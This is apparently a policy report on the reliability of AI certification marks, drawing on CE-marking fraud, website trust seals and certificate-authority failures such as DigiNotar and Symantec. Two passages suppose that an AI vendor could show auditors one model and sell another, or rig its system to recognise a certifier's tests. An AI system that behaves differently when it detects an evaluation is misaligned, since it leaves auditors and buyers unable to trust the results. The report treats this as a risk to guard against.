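CE marking has been used on other goods for decades, and that record shows which of these weaknesses matter. In the spring of 2020, hospitals and governments ran short of protective masks and bought them from new suppliers. In the EU, a notified body must examine the design of a filtering respirator, such as an FFP2 mask, and then keep checking production. The body's number follows the CE letters. Many of the masks on offer came with papers that did not prove these checks had been done.

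The European Safety Federation, a trade association for makers and suppliers of protective equipment, collected and published suspicious certificates. Some used the names of real notified bodies that had not issued them. Others came from real companies that were not designated for protective equipment, though some were notified bodies for other goods, such as machinery. A typical document had a CE logo, a stamp and a title like "certificate of compliance". The federation warned that these documents had no legal value as proof that a mask met EU rules. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, opened an inquiry into fake pandemic supplies in March 2020.

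The second kind is harder to spot than an invented issuer, because a buyer who looks the company up will find that it exists and is a notified body. Only the list of what it may assess reveals the problem. NANDO published these lists at the time, but a purchasing manager whose wards were running out of masks had little time to learn how the system worked. The AI codes will allow the same kind of check, and companies under pressure to adopt AI may skip it just as often.

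### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with a CE marking backed by certification from TÜV Rheinland, a genuine notified body in Germany. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, several hundred thousand women around the world had PIP implants.

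The certificate was genuine. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system and design documents, and its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008. They announced every visit beforehand, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the industrial gel. During those years TÜV Rheinland did not have the implants inspected or check PIP's business records, where the silicone purchases could have exposed the fraud.

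A court in Marseille convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in December 2013 and sentenced him to four years in prison. German and French courts ruled differently on the liability of TÜV Rheinland, which maintained that PIP had deceived it too. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued it for €40,000, and the German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. The court answered in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, inspect devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim that June, finding no such evidence in TÜV Rheinland's case. But the Paris Court of Appeal held in May 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, and litigation over compensation continued.

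PIP had used a procedure in which the notified body examines the quality system and the design file. Jacobs and colleagues note that the AI Act's notified-body procedure largely mirrors the EU's standard version of this one. The AI Act gives notified bodies stronger powers, including access to training and test data. They can demand further tests, and must run their own if the provider's don't satisfy them. But their regular audits need not be unannounced, whereas the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a surprise audit at least once every five years. A dishonest AI company could show auditors one model and sell another, much as PIP did with its gel, and this would be easier because it involves changing a file rather than hiding drums of silicone.

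### What happens to those who misuse the mark

Article 30 of Regulation 765/2008, which contains the general rules on CE marking, requires each member state to act against improper use and to set penalties that deter it, which may include criminal penalties for serious cases. The same article bans other signs that could mislead people about what the CE marking means or looks like. A logo for "CE-certified fair AI" would be hard to defend.

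Under Article 83 of the AI Act, an authority that finds a CE marking wrongly used, a declaration of conformity missing or a system unregistered first orders the provider to fix the problem within a set time. If the provider doesn't, the authority can restrict the system or have it withdrawn from the market.

Under Article 99, a provider that fails in its duties, including those to assess, declare, mark and register, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Misleading an authority or a notified body in answer to a request carries a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1%. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, and the European Parliament and Council extended this to slightly larger ones. If Pellworth has a turnover of €20 million, the most it could be fined for a false CE marking is €600,000. That might not deter it if the marking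 helps it win contracts with fifty hospitals.

These fines also mostly don't apply to a company that puts "CE" on an ordinary chatbot, which needs no marking, because they penalize suppliers of high-risk systems who breach their duties. National penalties under the general rules would have to cover that case, and they vary from country to country.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fills part of the gap for voluntary marks. It bans companies outright from displaying "a trust mark, quality mark or equivalent" without the necessary authorisation, and from claiming an approval they don't have. These bans would cover Orlund's copied logo and probably a false claim of notified-body approval. But the directive protects only consumers, so the hospital would have to rely on contract law or on a separate directive against misleading advertising between businesses, which has no similar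 list of outright bans.

These rules clearly cover copied logos, but a company that invents its own label has arguably authorised its use. Directive 2024/825, which member states have had to apply since 27 September 2026, closes this loophole for sustainability labels. A company may show consumers such a label only if a public authority set it up or if it is based on a certification scheme that is open to all traders on fair terms, has a procedure for withdrawing the label, and uses an independent third party to monitor compliance. The directive also forbids presenting an environmental claim about part of a product as if it applied to the whole, which is similar to what this report calls a transferred mark.

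The directive's definition of a sustainability label includes social characteristics, and its introduction mentions equal treatment and inclusion among these. The definition might therefore already cover a badge promising consumers "fair AI", although it wasn't written with AI in mind, but it would not cover a badge for security or accuracy. Extending the same rule to all AI labels, and to business buyers, would make the "Global Council for Fair Hiring AI" illegal without anyone having to prove its certificates wrong.

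### Was it ever a quality seal?

Defenders of CE marking could answer much of this by saying that buyers misread the mark. It is a legal declaration that lets a product circulate in the EU and shows the authorities whom to hold responsible. The Commission warns consumers that the letters don't mean the EU or any other authority has approved a product as safe. On this view, the mark is like the signature on a tax return, which identifies who is responsible for the figures but doesn't show that they are right.

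This is correct as an account of the law, and it explains why the marking can be useful even though anyone can copy it. A provider has to put its claims in writing, and if they are false, the signed document can later be used against it. Many firms wouldn't risk using the marking with a false declaration under a real company's name.

It is a weaker defence of how the marking will work in practice. Article 48 requires a digital marking to be easy to reach from the screen where people use the system, and it regulates advertising that mentions the marking. Neither rule makes much sense if the marking is meant only for inspectors. Countries have also been slow to set up the authorities that would inspect these systems. The nurses have the most at stake, but they have no right to see the technical documentation behind the declaration.

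A hospital that sees a CE marking on Screener in 2028 should read it as Pellworth's own promise. The hospital could then ask Pellworth for the supporting test results, starting with how Screener ranked nurses who trained abroad.

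## Did trust seals on websites identify trustworthy sites?

Websites have displayed voluntary trust seals since 1997, and researchers have compared sites that have them with sites that don't. Sites with the best-known privacy seal were worse than the rest, and sites with security seals were about the same.

### Where the seals came from

In the late 1990s, many Americans worried about how online shops would use their names, addresses and card numbers. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, decided not to ask Congress for a general privacy law yet, partly because the industry had started seal programmes. The first was TRUSTe, according to the agency's report, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999). A business consortium and a digital rights group launched it as a non-profit in June 1997, and two years later it had more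 than 500 members. BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureaus, which handle consumer complaints, had 42 sites after four months. WebTrust, run by the American and Canadian accountants' institutes, had 19.

Websites paid for their seals, and BBBOnLine charged between $150 and $3,000 a year, depending on sales. Some companies also gave TRUSTe funding beyond the fees. Microsoft both funded TRUSTe and held its seal, according to Internet News' *Microsoft Becomes TRUSTe Sponsor and Licensee*. WebTrust was the most demanding seal, because an accountant had to spend 50 to 100 hours on the first audit. *Do Privacy Seals in E-Commerce Really Work?* reports that by January 2002 WebTrust had only 31 sites, while TRUSTe had more than 2,000.

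Members of a seal program put a small image on their privacy policy, registration form or checkout page. TRUSTe originally had three images, graded by how a site handled personal data, but soon replaced them with one. Connolly (2008), in *Trustmark Schemes Struggle to Protect Privacy*, quotes one explanation, that no site wanted to display the worst grade. Tiered certificates for AI could have the same problem.

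Other companies sold security seals. They scanned a customer's site for weaknesses, usually daily or weekly, and supplied a badge if the scan found nothing serious.

### Edelman's comparison

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested privacy seals by comparing about half a million popular sites with the issuers' member lists. To judge the sites without relying on the issuers, Edelman used tests by SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat, and counted any site that failed them as untrustworthy. SiteAdvisor's programs visited websites automatically, typed a new email address into each form and counted the junk mail that arrived. They also installed any software a site offered and scanned for spyware, which secretly tracks what people do on their computers.

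| Sites | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A site with TRUSTe's seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. The difference remained statistically significant among sites that offered downloads or had sign-up forms. Edelman checked this because TRUSTe's members might run more complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

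BBBOnLine's result looks much better, but it is based on only 287 sites. At the ordinary rate, about seven of them would have been untrustworthy, and there would be three or fewer by chance about 7% of the time. Edelman says the good result also holds among the more complicated sites, but the estimate for those sites is negative, though that could be chance too. There is too little data to show that BBBOnLine's members were better than other sites.

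### How a seal can lower the chance that a site is honest

Suppose 950 of 1,000 online shops are honest, so a shopper who picks one at random has a 95% chance of finding an honest one. A seal scheme opens, and 95 of the honest shops (10%) apply and get the seal. The dishonest shops are keener to get it, so 30 of the 50 apply. The scheme rejects half of those, leaving 15 with the seal (30% of all the dishonest shops).

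Now 110 shops have the seal and 95 of them are honest, so the chance that a sealed shop is honest is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.110 ≈ 86%.

Of the 890 shops without the seal, 855 (96%) are honest. A shopper who looks for the seal is more than three times as likely to end up with a dishonest shop as one who avoids it. Edelman proves that, in general, a seal raises the chance that a site is honest only if honest sites get it at a higher rate than dishonest ones. In the real data, about 0.17% of trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones.

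The imaginary scheme does some vetting, since it turns down 15 of its 125 applicants, or 12%. TRUSTe (2006) cited the same figure, 12% of applicants not certified, as evidence of rigour when it replied to an early version of Edelman's study. The example shows why this figure can't establish whether vetting is rigorous unless we also know who applied.

Dishonest sites are more eager to get a seal because they have more to gain. A famous shop already has its customers' trust, so a seal adds little. A site that collects email addresses to send spam needs strangers to enter theirs, so a seal is worth more to it. If a scheme requires only a fee and a written privacy policy, both sites can qualify with about the same effort and expense. A strict scheme would make the spam site give up the practice it profits from.

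TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how much email a member could send and didn't restrict what its software could do to a visitor's computer. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* points out that issuers are paid for each certificate and get nothing for a rejection, so TRUSTe had little reason to tighten its rules. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and decided that none required a member to change anything.

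Edelman also expected the seal to become less reliable over time, as dubious sites joined to benefit from the first members' reputation. The untrustworthy share of members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. These figures cover TRUSTe's whole list, not just the popular sites in the table. The early figures are rough because Edelman had to judge the old members by their later behaviour. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that later holders of a new AI mark will be as good as the first few.

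TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes judged sites too harshly. A site could send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules, so the figures don't show that members broke them. But SiteAdvisor tested sites with and without the seal in the same way, so harshness alone wouldn't explain the gap. Visitors who saw the seal probably cared more about spam and spyware than about what TRUSTe's rules covered.

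TRUSTe also said that one of the four bad sites Edelman had named was never a member and was on its list because of a database error. TRUSTe may therefore not have certified that site, but a careful visitor would have checked a seal against the same list. Connolly counted more than a dozen sites that TRUSTe said it had listed by mistake, many of them for over a year.

### Narrow, expired and copied seals

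Even a genuine seal could cover less than visitors thought. When AOL, then a large internet provider, gave members' details to telemarketers in 1999, TRUSTe took no action because its seal covered www.aol.com but not members.aol.com, where people went after they joined. That year, music software from RealNetworks secretly reported what its users listened to. TRUSTe declined to investigate because the seal covered the company's website but not its software.

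Connolly also looked for sites whose privacy policies claimed membership of PrivacyBot, a cheap scheme at $100 a year. Of 22 such sites, 13 had expired seals, five gave no way to check, one had only provisional status and three were confirmed members. BBBOnLine closed its privacy programme in July 2008, but many sites went on displaying the seal. TRUSTe listed 125 sites that falsely claimed its seal.

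### What the security scans missed

One might expect more from security seals than from privacy seals, because scanning for security flaws is easier to automate than judging how a company treats personal data. *Clubbing Seals* (Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues, 2014) studied ten companies that sold security seals for $84 to $2,388 a year and found 8,302 sites that used them.

The researchers first matched 2,238 of these sites with unsealed sites of the same kind and similar popularity. They then looked for nine signs of how carefully a site was run, such as whether it protected login cookies from being read by malicious scripts. Only three of the nine differed significantly, and the unsealed sites did better on two of those. These signs show good habits but don't reveal actual weaknesses, so the researchers also tried breaking in. They asked 1,000 sealed sites for permission, and nine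 agreed. They spent at most one working day on each and found serious flaws in seven. At three of the four shops, they could order goods at whatever price they liked. The nine sites are a small and perhaps unusual sample, but the scans had missed these flaws.

The researchers found a flaw in one shop by accident. Their message asking for permission contained the word "don't", and the apostrophe caused a database error, a classic sign that outsiders can send commands to a site's database.

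Van Goethem and colleagues built an online test shop with 12 planted flaws and bought seals, or got free trials, from eight of the companies. Two companies found none of the flaws and the best found five. Three ordinary scanning programs found five or six each. The researchers could also hide the flaws from all the seal companies by adding two lines to the shop's settings, which recognised the companies' scanners by their internet addresses and sent them to a harmless page. An AI vendor might similarly set up its system to recognise a certifier's tests.

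Even when scans worked, seals could help attackers find vulnerable sites. When a scan found a flaw, most of the companies gave the owner a few days to repair it and then hid the seal. Ordinary visitors couldn't tell such a site from one that had never bought a seal, but attackers could, because the code that loads the image was still on the page. Van Goethem and colleagues visited all the sealed sites daily for two months and saw seals vanish or reappear on 333 of them. Some owners may have let their contracts lapse, but an attacker with a list of the 333 sites would know where to try first. The attacker could then buy a seal for their own site, record the scanner's tests and run them against the victim's site to find the exact flaw.

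A missing seal does little to warn customers, as the case of the retailer Geeks.com shows. ScanAlert withdrew its "Hacker Safe" seal from the site several times in 2007. Criminals broke in that year, and ScanAlert thought this had most likely happened while the seal was down, according to *'Hacker safe' Web site gets hit by hacker* (2008). Customers at that time would have seen an ordinary shop with no warning.

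When a site has a flaw, removing its seal helps attackers, but leaving the seal up misleads visitors. Van Goethem and colleagues found no technical solution and could only suggest that owners repair flaws before the grace period ends. Certifiers of AI systems will face the same choice when a retest finds a weakness that outsiders can exploit.

### The FTC's two cases

The FTC took action against two issuers, including ControlScan, which had sold seals since 2005. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2010), ControlScan gave its "Privacy Protected" seal to companies that had posted a privacy policy, without checking how they handled data. Companies that hadn't posted a policy could get a "Privacy Reviewed" seal. Companies whose sites had a severe security weakness could get a "Registered Member" seal and keep it indefinitely. The seals displayed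 the current date, usually beside the word "verified", although ControlScan never did daily reviews and for some seals did no further reviews.

ControlScan settled with the FTC in February 2010 and had to tell its customers to take the seals down. The FTC suspended the $750,000 court judgment because the company couldn't pay, and ControlScan's founder gave up $102,000 (FTC, 2010).

TRUSTe promised to review every member each year, but the FTC's *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015) alleges that it skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. After becoming a for-profit company in 2008, TRUSTe also kept recertifying members whose privacy policies called it a non-profit. In November 2014 it agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*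 (2014).

TRUSTe said that it had skipped less than 10% of the reviews due, all for clients with multi-year contracts. Its chief executive added that most of these clients had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year (*FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014)). Consumer groups complained that the payment was too low to deter anyone. The FTC replied that it reflected a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The payment works out at less than $200 per skipped review, which is a weak deterrent given that the skipped reviews went unnoticed for years.

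### What worked better

The trouble with seals may have been limited to lenient schemes. The stricter BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory complaints record and answer detailed questions about their practices. WebTrust sent accountants back every three months. Edelman credits BBBOnLine's checks for its better result, and may be right, though the numbers are small. But BBBOnLine's checks were slow, applicants had to queue, and it had only about 700 members when it closed. TRUSTe, which relied mostly on what applicants reported about themselves, had about 2,400. Websites could choose their issuer, and most chose the easier one. A strict AI mark would have the same problem unless buyers insisted on it, which is a good reason to require it in purchasing rules, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose.

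Seals also became harder to forge. Clicking on TRUSTe's seal opened a page on TRUSTe's own website that gave the member's name and the seal's validity date. A dishonest site could copy the image but couldn't add a page to TRUSTe's site. In October 2000, TRUSTe sued two sites that had ignored its demands to remove the seal, and both then took it down.

This protected only visitors who clicked and read carefully. Connolly reports that fraudsters had already built counterfeit verification pages. Van Goethem and colleagues found that a forger could do without one, because the genuine, clickable seal of any of the ten companies could be made to appear on a fake copy of a certified shop. A visitor who clicked it would reach the seal company's real page, which confirmed that the real shop was secure. The only clue was that the web address on that page differed slightly from the fake shop's address.

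## How did forged website certificates come to be detected?

Visitors in the seal study had to click on a seal and compare two web addresses by eye to spot the fake shop. Browsers make a stricter check on every visit, using website certificates. Forgers still obtained false certificates, and until the 2010s a site's real owner had no dependable way to find out.

### What a browser checks

A website certificate links a web address to a public key. Certificate authorities, which issue these certificates, mainly check whether the applicant controls the address. In one method, explained on the website of the Certificate Transparency project (discussed below), the authority gives the applicant a random value to add to the site's records in DNS, the public directory that computers use to find websites. Only someone who controls the address can add the value, and a program can check whether it is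 there. The authority then signs a certificate containing the address and the applicant's public key.

Suppose the hospital's buyer opens Orlund's website to search its registry. The site sends its own certificate and its issuer's certificates, which form a chain. The authority keeps its most important secret key, the root key, in a vault-like facility and uses it to sign an intermediate certificate. The intermediate key then signs the certificates of ordinary websites.

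The buyer's browser or operating system comes with a list of trusted root certificates, called a root store. The browser uses the public key in each certificate to test the signature on the one below it, and accepts the chain only if it ends at a root on the list. It also compares the address in the site's certificate with the one the buyer typed, checks the dates, and makes the site prove it has the matching secret key. If any check fails, the browser warns the buyer.

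A valid certificate proves that its holder controls a web address, but not necessarily who the holder is. Pellworth can have a genuine certificate for its fake check page because it does control that address, which is one letter away from Orlund's. Extended validation certificates also check the company's legal identity, but browsers don't require them.

### One careless issuer was enough

Browsers used to accept a certificate for any site from any authority in the root store. A certificate for google.com worked even if it came from a company Google had never dealt with. A forger also had to get between the user and the site, for example by corrupting the DNS directory. Few thieves can do that to many people at once, but a government or a large internet provider can.

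Two attacks in 2011 showed how serious the problem was. In March, someone broke into an account belonging to a partner of Comodo, a large certificate authority, and ordered nine certificates for seven names, including sites run by Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft. According to Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011), the company revoked all nine as soon as it discovered them, and only one, for Yahoo's login page, appeared on the internet. The attack came mainly from Iranian IP addresses. Comodo suspected a government, partly because the certificates were useless to anyone who didn't control the DNS.

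### DigiNotar

The second attack, on the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar, did far more harm. DigiNotar had begun as a collaboration of notaries and also issued certificates for the Dutch government. *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's final report on the break-in (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), traced the intruder's first entry to 17 June 2011, through DigiNotar's public web servers. The intruder reached the protected part of the network on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July.

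DigiNotar kept its secret keys in a separate hardware device, and staff had to activate them with smartcards. If staff had left a key active, the intruder could use the issuing computers to make the device sign certificates, without copying the key. The signatures on the false certificates were therefore valid, so a browser that checked them would find nothing wrong.

On 19 July DigiNotar's staff repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against the company's records, and it showed certificates that nobody had ordered. Staff revoked those they could identify and found more over the next eight days. By the end of July they believed the problem was over, but they had missed a certificate covering every address ending in google.com.

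In August, attackers used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, which could have let them read emails and collect passwords. On 28 August, 40 days after DigiNotar discovered the break-in, a customer of an Iranian internet provider asked on a Google support forum why Chrome was blocking Gmail. Chrome blocked it because of certificate pinning, which restricted the certificates the browser would accept for Google's own sites. Someone using another browser, or using Chrome to visit a site it didn't pin, would probably have seen no warning.

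Hoogstraaten and colleagues found 531 false certificates, but the list is incomplete because the intruder had tampered with the records. They also counted 298,140 internet addresses from which browsers had encountered the false Google certificate and checked with DigiNotar whether it was still valid. Of these addresses, 95% were in Iran. Most of the addresses they sampled outside Iran belonged to services that people use to disguise their location. The count is only a rough guide to the number of victims, because several people can share an address and some older browsers did not make this check.

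DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on 29 August. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in the company on 3 September, and most of the browser makers that still trusted it then stopped. They had to reject the genuine certificates too, because the intruder could have made copies with the same serial numbers and dates, and nobody could be sure which certificates were safe. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

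### Putting every certificate on public record

Pinning had caught the false certificate, but it protected only the sites that a browser maker had chosen to include. Two Google engineers, Ben Laurie and Adam Langley, had a broader plan, which Langley announced in *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on his blog, ImperialViolet. Certificate authorities would enter certificates in public logs, browsers would check for proof that they had been logged, and website owners would watch the logs for certificates they hadn't ordered.

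When Orlund applies for a certificate today, the authority first checks that Orlund controls the address. It then makes a precertificate, a draft containing the same information plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority sends the draft to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to adding the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The authority puts these timestamps into the final certificate, signs it and sends it to Orlund.

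Chrome and Safari require certificates to have timestamps from at least two public logs. A forger who controls a certificate authority must therefore either record the false certificate publicly or have these browsers reject it.

The logs don't check whether a certificate is forged, so the site's owner has to notice a false entry, normally by subscribing to a monitor, a service that reads new entries and sends an alert when one mentions the site. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), the original technical specification, does require a log to reject any certificate whose chain doesn't lead to a known root, but mainly to prevent people from flooding the log with junk.

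### How a log proves that it hasn't been altered

A public log would be of little use if its operator could secretly delete entries, so logs use a hash tree to prevent this. In a log with eight certificates, for example, the log first computes the SHA-256 hash of each, which is 32 bytes long (the 64 characters mentioned earlier are the same 32 bytes written out). It then joins the hashes of certificates 1 and 2 and hashes the result, and does the same for 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8. It joins and hashes the four results in pairs to get two hashes, then does the same with those two to get the root hash, which it signs and publishes. Changing any of the eight certificates would change the root hash.

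To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: the hash of certificate 4, the joint hash of 1 and 2, and the joint hash of 5 to 8. The checker hashes certificate 3, then combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If the final hash equals the signed root hash, certificate 3 is in the log. The checker doesn't need to see the other seven certificates.

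Each additional level of the tree doubles the number of certificates it can hold and adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of n certificates, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. A log with about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576) needs

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes.

The hashes of all the certificates in that log would take up more than 33 million bytes. A proof needs only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes, even for a log with a billion entries.

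A similar proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the root hash when the log had four certificates, and the log now has eight. The operator supplies the joint hash of certificates 5 to 8, and the monitor combines it with the old root hash. If the result matches the new root hash, the first four certificates are still there, unchanged and in the same order. If an operator showed one version of the log to Orlund and another to everyone else, the two versions would have different root hashes, and anyone who compared them would have signed evidence of the fraud.

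Browsers don't normally wait for a proof while a page loads, because that would slow loading. They rely on signed timestamps, which are only promises by log operators to add the certificates. If an operator doesn't add a certificate, the signed timestamp is evidence of the broken promise, because the operator can't produce a proof for an entry that isn't in the log.

### What the logs exposed

In September 2015, Google found in the logs a precertificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. Chrome had required logging for extended validation certificates since January of that year. Google's *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) says that the precertificate came from an internal test at Symantec and was valid for one day. Google had no reason to believe users were at risk.

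Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 such test certificates without the address owners' knowledge. Google's staff searched the logs for a few minutes and found more. After another audit, Symantec admitted to issuing another 164 certificates for addresses it didn't own and 2,458 for addresses nobody had registered. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) required the company to log all new certificates from June 2016.

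The new log entries helped to expose a worse problem in January 2017, when an independent researcher who had analysed the logs reported suspicious certificates from Symantec. The company had let partners issue certificates in its name. *CA/Symantec Issues*, a list of failures kept by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives 127 confirmed cases at one partner, CrossCert in South Korea.

Symantec replied that it had relied on the partners' audits under WebTrust, a programme run by the accountants' institutes behind the website seal of the same name. But CrossCert had cut the scope of its audit to save money, another partner had used an unlicensed auditor, and Symantec hadn't noticed the missing coverage or several other gaps. Outsiders searched the public record, which anyone could do without Symantec's permission, and found errors that auditors paid by the companies had missed. This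 is useful evidence for AI certification, which depends almost entirely on audits.

The browser makers agreed to remove trust in stages. Under the timetable in Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017), Chrome would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 starting in April 2018, and all certificates from Symantec's old systems starting in October 2018. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert. Browsers had stopped trusting DigiNotar within days, but they gave Symantec's customers more than a year to replace their certificates because an abrupt ban would have broken many honest websites.

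Entrust lost Chrome's trust even though no one had broken into its systems. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve, and announced that Chrome would reject certificates that Entrust issued after 11 November 2024. Chrome used the logs' timestamps to date certificates, so Entrust couldn't get around the deadline by backdating them. Entrust's chief executive, quoted in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, replied that the events had "no security implications". That may be true of each event, but Google was judging whether the company was reliable enough to keep a power that could endanger every user.

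### When nobody reads the log

Public logs help detect unauthorized certificates only if someone checks them. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare, which uses that address for its DNS lookup service, hadn't approved them. Fina said they were internal tests. Fina had entered them in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders pointed them out.

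Cloudflare didn't notice the certificates itself, even though it operates logs and sells monitoring. Its system didn't send alerts for certificates that name a numeric address, and its staff had left alerts switched off for some of its addresses because they received too many notices to review by hand. Two reports from outsiders then failed to reach the right team before a third did.

Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products didn't trust Fina, although Microsoft's did. Fina had also chosen to log the certificates, which a forger would not have done, since most of the programs that use 1.1.1.1 don't require logging.

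### Why cancelling a certificate didn't work

Once a false certificate is found, browsers must also stop accepting it. ImperialViolet's *Revocation doesn't work* (2011) describes two ways for a browser to learn that an authority has revoked a certificate. The browser can download a signed list of revoked serial numbers, or it can ask the authority about a single certificate. The count of victims in the DigiNotar case came from requests of the second kind.

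An attacker can often get around this check. An authority's server is sometimes unreachable, and refusing to open a page each time would have annoyed users, so browsers usually opened it without an answer. But an attacker who can redirect someone's traffic to a fake Gmail can generally block the check too. Langley, on ImperialViolet (2012), compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". They were also slow, with a mean of nearly a second for a successful check, and they revealed to the authority which sites people visited.

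Even when the authority answers, it can expose a forged certificate only if it can tell that the certificate is forged. DigiNotar's server rejected only certificates on its list of revoked ones, so it didn't reject the Google certificate, which DigiNotar didn't know about. On 1 September 2011, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to reject every certificate that wasn't in the company's records. A registry of AI certificates should likewise treat a number missing from its records as invalid.

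Browser makers can also block particular certificates themselves, as Google did with Symantec's false precertificate and Microsoft with Fina's. This works well for a few notorious cases, but it depends on someone reporting them.

### Shorter lifetimes

If revocation is unreliable, certificates can be made to expire sooner, since every browser checks the expiry date even when it can't contact the authority. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate is accurate when issued but becomes less reliable over time, as addresses change hands and keys leak.

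| Certificates issued | Maximum lifetime | How long an authority can rely on one check of control |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

In December 2026, website certificates can be valid for at most 200 days. DigiCert issues them for 199 days and will reduce this to 99 days on 1 March 2027.

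If a thief copies a website's secret key at a random moment, the certificate has on average half its life left. That was 199 days under the old limit, and it will be less than 24 days in 2029. But the shorter limit would have made only a small difference to the people in Iran, because a 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, two days before the post about Gmail.

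Frequent renewal also means more work for websites. Encryption Consulting, which sells services in this field, says companies won't be able to keep up with renewals by hand. The CA/Browser Forum expects the change to encourage automation. Its rules already require authorities to revoke some faulty certificates within 24 hours, so a website may already need to replace one that quickly.

None of the 30 authorities that took part voted against the ballot, although five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. The authorities may have felt that they had little choice, because they can't sell certificates that iPhones reject. *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty seven days* (Ristić, 2025) reports that they had refused to accept shorter lifetimes before 2020, and that Apple forced the 398-day limit on them anyway.

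### Which of these conditions hold for AI certification?

The web's defences work because browsers check certificates automatically. When browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar, even users who had never heard of it were protected. AI certification has no automatic check yet, so the hospital's buyer still has to look up each certificate by hand. Engineers could build one with existing technology, perhaps with public logs of AI certificates too.

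AI certification has only a partial equivalent of the browser makers' power to exclude an issuer. An accreditation body can withdraw its recognition of Orlund, and an EU member state can withdraw a notified body's designation. But neither decision removes Orlund's logo from Pellworth's website or stops the hospital from buying Screener. Four browser makers could end Symantec's certificate business because nearly everyone used their software to reach its customers' websites. No company has a similar position between AI vendors and their buyers. A large insurer or public purchasing agency could refuse certificates from a bad issuer, but only for its own customers or contracts.

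Website certificates and AI certificates differ most in what they certify. A program can test whether an applicant controls a web address, and repeat the test every ten days at almost no cost. A program could just as easily check whether Orlund issued certificate 4471 for version 3 of Screener, so the web's methods could deal with most copied marks, invented issuers and stale marks. It is much harder to determine whether Screener treats foreign-trained nurses fairly, and assessors can't reassess that every 47 days if each audit takes weeks.

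Website owners also have a strong reason to report false certificates. Google knew it hadn't ordered the certificate Symantec issued in its name, and wanted it gone. But if Orlund gives Screener an undeserved certificate, the company named on it is Pellworth, which has no reason to complain.

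## How did ordinary grain come to be sold as certified organic?

Sellers of false organic grain had no reason to complain, and their customers couldn't tell that anything was wrong. Whether grain is organic depends on how it was grown and handled. A laboratory can find traces of some forbidden pesticides, but a clean test doesn't show that the farmer avoided synthetic fertiliser. Testing meat from animals that ate the grain reveals even less. The Counter's *In the largest prosecution of organic fraud in U.S. history* calls such products virtually indistinguishable from ordinary ones, which leaves the label as the public's only assurance.

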